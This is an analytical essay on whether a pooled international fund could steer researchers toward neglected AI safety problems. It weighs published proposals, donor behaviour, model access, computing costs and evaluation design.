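*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. The project would hire leading researchers, give them engineers and computing power, and negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. The paper's only guidance on research topics is that "exceptional leaders and governance structures" should direct the work toward critical questions. It also cites Gavi and the Global Fund, but as models for a separate body that would spread access to AI.

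*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a more specific 2022 Stanford University plan by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, describes an institute that the United States and allied democracies would pay for together. Member governments would agree on broad research areas. An independent academic committee would then choose projects from a competitive call, and government representatives would take no part in reviewing them.

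The institute's finances could undermine this separation. The common fund would cover running costs and help start the first projects, but later work would need money from governments, companies or foundations with an interest in it. A donor could influence the research by paying for only some of the committee's choices. The institute would also have covered AI research in general, not only safety.

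The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published a much larger plan. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that European governments and partners such as Britain and Canada spend €30–35 billion over three years on trustworthy general-purpose AI. Programme directors would spend three months refining and defending a research plan, then run it for five to seven years with wide freedom to award grants. Each programme would have to tackle a problem that universities and companies were unlikely to take on alone. At least a quarter of the resources would go to foundational research, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect money to drift toward quick applications otherwise.

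Governments would vote on strategy, with votes partly weighted by how much each had paid. Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep governments out of daily decisions, and warn that countries with more influence over funding might favour their own industries. An expert board would advise on the first programmes, and its members would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. This would partly protect the board from political appointments, but members may nominate people who share their view of the field.

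Other proposals have less to do with funding neglected research. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has sketched a "CERN for AI" that would develop AI for civilian use and become the leading developer, though he concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized powers build competitive models together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals under which only a joint laboratory could train models above a set amount of computation. Such a laboratory could assign its own staff to neglected topics without attracting academics through grants. But its leaders would make nearly all the choices, and like companies, they would want research that made their own models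 work better.

The proposal closest to a large pooled fund came from a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, reproduces their recommendations. The scientists asked governments, philanthropists and companies to support a series of independent "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds", which would eventually reach a third of global spending on AI research and development. Verification here means ways for outsiders, including rival states, to check a developer's claims about an AI system. The scientists named verification and foundational safety research as priorities but gave no rule for choosing topics within them.

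According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 that others invest in making AI more capable. The Forum puts the philanthropic money at about $200 million a year, which implies $80 billion for capabilities. (It also describes that investment as hundreds of billions, which would make the gap wider.) Their target of a third of capabilities investment would therefore be about $27 billion a year, more than 100 times what philanthropists now give. A fund that large would supply nearly all the money outside the companies, so it could not simply fill gaps left by others, and its list of topics would largely define the field.

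### The steering argument

The argument that a larger fund would move researchers to neglected problems has five premises.

| Premise | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Important safety problems are under-studied | Evidence | Expert ratings and counts of company papers |
| Companies and single donors will not fund them | Some evidence about companies, but evidence against it for single donors | Gaps in companies' papers; foundations' spending |
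| A pool can identify them | Analogy | CEPI's choice of diseases |
| Researchers will respond | Evidence from other fields | Studies of research grants |
| Other funders will not withdraw | Neither | Mixed results in health aid and crop research |

Newer evidence also supports the first premise. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about how attackers could use AI. Respondents said that funders framed their calls for proposals around either AI or cybersecurity, and that reviewers often lacked the expertise to judge work combining the two. Their answers are weaker evidence than a count of projects, since some respondents want grants for such work and the Forum is promoting an initiative to support it. But a joint fund might be well placed to notice a problem that falls between two fields.

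The second premise is too strong. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may gain enough from a public good to pay for it even if others contribute nothing. Single foundations have also paid for neglected work. The Paris Peace Forum attributes much of the growth in AI safety research after 2016 to one foundation. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, committed $100 million over five years to technology and security, with AI threats to critical infrastructure as its first priority. A more defensible premise is that single donors will miss some important problems or leave them too soon.

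The analogy behind the third premise is weak. AI safety has no equivalent of the WHO list of diseases that CEPI started from, and the Forum found no shared map of what funders already support in its area.

Researchers respond to funding, though it often takes a lot of money to influence them and the effect is often temporary. In the Forum's consultation, some said they adapted their programmes to the funding available rather than to the gaps they considered most important. This supports the fourth premise, but it also means a large fund with poorly chosen topics could draw researchers away from better ones.

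Nobody has tested the fifth premise for AI safety. The field has so few large donors that one donor's decision to leave could outweigh everything a modest pool contributes. If a foundation giving $10 million a year to a topic left because a pool had offered $6 million a year, the topic would have $4 million a year less.

### The entrenchment argument

The opposing argument has gaps of its own.

| Premise | Support | Basis |
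|---|---|---|
| A pool replaces several independent decisions | Neither | Donors can keep their own programmes |
| Its members must agree broadly | Analogy, with mixed results | CGIAR seeks consensus; Gavi has overruled objectors |
| Shared decisions disadvantage neglected topics | Evidence about unusual proposals only | A small penalty in panel meetings |
| The pool is large enough to narrow the field | Neither | No safety fund has been that large |

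The first premise holds only if the money comes out of existing grant programmes. Merging the main philanthropies' programmes could narrow the field, but a pool with the same charter could broaden it if the money came from governments that had never funded safety research.

Both arguments can also hold for the same fund at different times. A new fund might draw mathematicians into a neglected area of safety, appoint the most successful of them as reviewers, and still favour that area ten years later, when other areas need the money more.

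### Models, computing power and pay

Many AI safety researchers need access to models that only a few companies can provide, whereas a plant breeder can work on wheat without a seed company's permission. According to the Paris Peace Forum, industry released 87 notable AI models in 2025 and academia released one. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

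Companies can also withdraw access, and the European Commission's July 2026 plan for AI and cybersecurity includes contingency measures in case they do. This risk counts against a fund that only makes grants, because researchers could move to a new topic and then lose the models they need. But it may favour a pool that negotiates access for all its members, since a company would probably find it harder to refuse a dozen governments than one university. Nobody has shown that a research fund could secure lasting access this way.

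The problem is also worse for some topics than others. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop many tests of a model through ordinary online access. They need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to study what happens inside it, though an older model may be enough. Much theoretical work needs no access to models. A fund could avoid depending on companies by choosing topics that need less access, but companies would then shape its agenda by deciding what to withhold.

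According to the Paris Peace Forum, a model's measured ability in tests of dangerous abilities rises with the computing power the tester can afford, so a poorly funded team may underestimate the model. Dividing a budget among many small teams could therefore make models seem safer than they are. For this kind of research, a few large grants may be better, even though they concentrate the money.

The Forum found that higher pay and better equipment at AI companies also draw away people who combine machine learning and security skills, though it gives no salary figures. A fund would therefore have to spend more to change what researchers study, since companies might hire the newcomers it trains and assign them to other topics. The loss should be smaller in subjects that companies have little use for, which are also the most likely to need outside money.

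Ho and colleagues worry that if an international project hired safety researchers away from companies, fewer of them would work beside the people building the most advanced systems. They suggest joint appointments to address this. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left those countries for American companies, so it doesn't show how many would accept a job elsewhere.

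### Priorities that change faster than budgets

In early 2026, national AI institutes estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A few months earlier, they had estimated eight months. One American philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum that it needed at least five months to get from a call for proposals to the first payment, and blamed board approval and payment procedures. If the newer rate held, the tasks would more than double in length in that time and become about 200 times as long over a three-year grant.

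This strengthens the case against fixing topics for five years. It matters most for tests of current models and least for theory, which may stay useful through several generations of models. It is a weaker objection to pooling, because the slow funder in this example was a single philanthropic donor. A pool that already holds money can act quickly, as CEPI did with COVID-19 vaccines.

International agreement on priorities can also change faster than multilateral budgets usually do. In May 2026, a year after the first Singapore Consensus, more than 100 researchers from 13 countries updated it and moved cyber misuse to the front of its list of risks. A fund could collect pledges for five years but review its topics every six months. Frequent reviews would make it harder for academics to plan, so the fund would have to honour existing grants even after dropping their topics from new calls.

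### What rival states can share

Safety research can be more sensitive than crop research. A donor to CGIAR loses little if a rival country plants the same improved wheat. But Blomquist and colleagues explain that some safety methods also make AI more capable, so governments may want to share the benefits of safety but not the methods. In June 2026 the United States added a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. It shares the results only when it considers that appropriate, so an international panel has less information about what most needs study.

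Even allies have trouble acting together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* describes Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. France initially opposed taking part, but the European Union joined in late June 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, some experts and policymakers privately doubt that the United States is acting in good faith on AI safety and want mid-sized countries to form their own coalition.

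Rivalry therefore makes a fund with worldwide membership less likely and narrows the topics that such a fund could support, but it may help one neglected topic, verification. The scientists in Venice, who came from both China and the West, singled it out because governments that distrust each other need ways to check each other's promises. Companies have little commercial reason to develop these methods. An alliance of friendly states could share more of its research, but it would need verification less and would be less likely to get a rival to accept the results.

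### When AI systems do more of the research

AI systems now do some of the work that used to make it slow for scientists to change fields. The Paris Peace Forum reports that in under a month, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software, some of which human reviewers had missed for over 20 years. A scientist who can ask a model to explain an unfamiliar literature and write the code for a first experiment should need less time and money to enter a new field.

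Nobody has measured how much AI reduces the funding needed to get researchers to change direction. Myers estimated that the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding for a modest change, but his data predate these AI systems. If AI cut that to twice as much, the cost of moving 50 researchers in the earlier example would fall from $60 million to $30 million. If the same 12 people stayed on the topic because of the fund, each lasting change would cost $2.5 million instead of $5 million.

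However, AI would make it just as easy to leave. If the share of researchers who return to their old subjects rose from 60% to 80%, only six people would stay because of the fund, and each lasting change would again cost $5 million. The fund would still buy the same 90 additional years of research for half the price. Cheaper switching therefore helps a fund meant to solve a problem soon more than one meant to build a permanent community of specialists.

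Automating research with AI may make computing power scarcer relative to people. A neglected topic with three specialists could grow quickly if they had enough computing power to run many AI systems. A pool might then do more good by buying computing power in bulk than by recruiting researchers. But companies can use the same systems to enter a topic within weeks, so a problem on a fund's list might no longer be neglected by the time the fund awards its grants.

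### Alternatives to a pool

One large philanthropy can build a field quickly. The foundation that the Paris Peace Forum credits with much of the growth in AI safety supported fellowships, academic grants and new organisations at the same time. But this also gave the foundation's preferences great influence over the field.

Dependence on one donor is also risky. A research fund financed by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, then shut down when FTX collapsed in 2022. The Hewlett Foundation's cybersecurity programme gave $160 million over a decade before ending as planned in 2023, and no other donor fully replaced it.

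A pool spreads the risk of a donor leaving but does not remove it. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A field with one donor has a 41% chance of losing all its money within five years. With five equal donors who decide independently, that chance falls to about 1%, but the expected loss is still 41%. Five separate funders would protect the field as a whole equally well. Pooling adds protection for individual grant holders, because when one donor leaves, all of them can take a small cut, whereas a separate funder's departure may end all of its grants.

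Independent funders give unusual ideas more chances, but they can all miss the same problem or all pay for the same one. They could partly address this by sharing information while keeping their budgets separate. The Paris Peace Forum has proposed this for AI and cybersecurity: researchers and funders would agree on a list of priorities, and each funder would keep its own mandate. It planned to present the first results in November 2026. This arrangement costs much less than a pool and lets funders make their own grant decisions, but nobody has to pay for the topics that everyone leaves out. Companies would also help draw up the list, so they could influence it without giving any money, as the sugar industry did with American research on tooth decay.

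National programmes can respond to local needs. A participant in the Forum's consultation complained that the data used to test AI come mostly from rich countries and are mostly in English, so the tests underestimate risks elsewhere. But most G7 governments do not fund safety research themselves. Germany's planned AI security institute and Japan's safety institute do not pay for outside research. Italy has set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the money is venture capital for companies. For countries without specialists, contributing to a pool may be the only practical way to fund safety research soon.

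Prizes suit problems whose solutions a judge can check, such as proving a theorem or repairing a known software flaw. Like other pull funding, they require the sponsor to identify the problem and specify a solution in advance. Entrants also pay their own costs until they win, which favors companies with plenty of computing power over the academics a fund might want to attract. Zhang and colleagues welcomed an American and British prize for technologies that protect privacy, but thought governments would need to do much more.

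A pooled fund has the clearest advantage over these alternatives in buying computing power, negotiating access to models and giving small countries a way to contribute, but these strengths don't guarantee that it will fund neglected topics.

### What a fund built to steer would need

A fund meant to steer research would first need a published baseline showing how much money, computing power and research each topic already receives. Existing reviews of published work are a start, but companies would have to disclose at least the rough scale of their unpublished research, and they may refuse. The fund would also have to pay analysts to update the figures several times a year. Publishing the gaps could lead funders to give too much to the same topic. If five funders each give $2 million to a topic that is short of $2 million, it ends up with $8 million too much. The baseline therefore has to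 include planned grants as well as past ones.

The fund would then need a rule for filling gaps, with its scientific panel setting a funding target for each topic before seeing any donor's conditions. If the fund paid the whole difference between the target and what other donors gave, it would encourage them to leave. It could replace only half of what they withdraw, or calculate gaps from the previous year's figures, but either change would leave some topics short of money when a donor left for good reasons. The fund's own grants would also look lopsided, and its members would have to explain to their parliaments why it was spending so little on the best-known risks.

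Capping earmarks for each topic would work better than capping their total. In a $100 million fund with ten topics that should each receive $10 million, donors could earmark $30 million evenly across three topics and the fund could still meet every target. If they earmarked all $30 million for one topic, the other nine would have to share $70 million, or about $7.8 million each. The fund could accept earmarks up to each topic's target and refuse the rest. Some donors would take the refused money elsewhere, and a government that can legally pay only for cybersecurity might not join.

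Donors would have to stay out of grant selection, as they would in the Stanford plan. The rule would also have to cover the choice of panel members and decisions about which approved projects to pay for, because donors could use either to influence the results. This would be a particular disadvantage for an AI safety fund, because companies employ many of the best-informed reviewers. Companies might also offer less access to their models if they had no say over the research. The fund could ask them to agree to give all grant winners access before it invites applications, but a company might reasonably refuse access to researchers it had not yet been able to check for security risks.

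To recruit newcomers, the fund would have to pay for training and for time with people who know the subject. The Alignment Project's first round wasn't set up to cover either in full. Each grant would cost more, the early results would probably be weaker, and some newcomers would leave for companies. Experienced safety researchers would also have reason to complain, since some of their proposals would lose to less polished ones.

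Finally, an evaluation would have to follow rejected applicants as well as winners, and it would need far more of both than any safety fund has had. Suppose evaluators record whether each person has moved to the fund's topic two years later, and about half have. With the Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists, they could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more between the groups. To detect a difference of 10 points, they would need about 390 people in each group, and 390 grants at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 would cost about £175 million. Evaluators would need fewer people if they measured how far each person's work had moved, not just whether it had. A smaller fund could also combine several rounds, but many of its original topics might be out of date by the time it had enough results.
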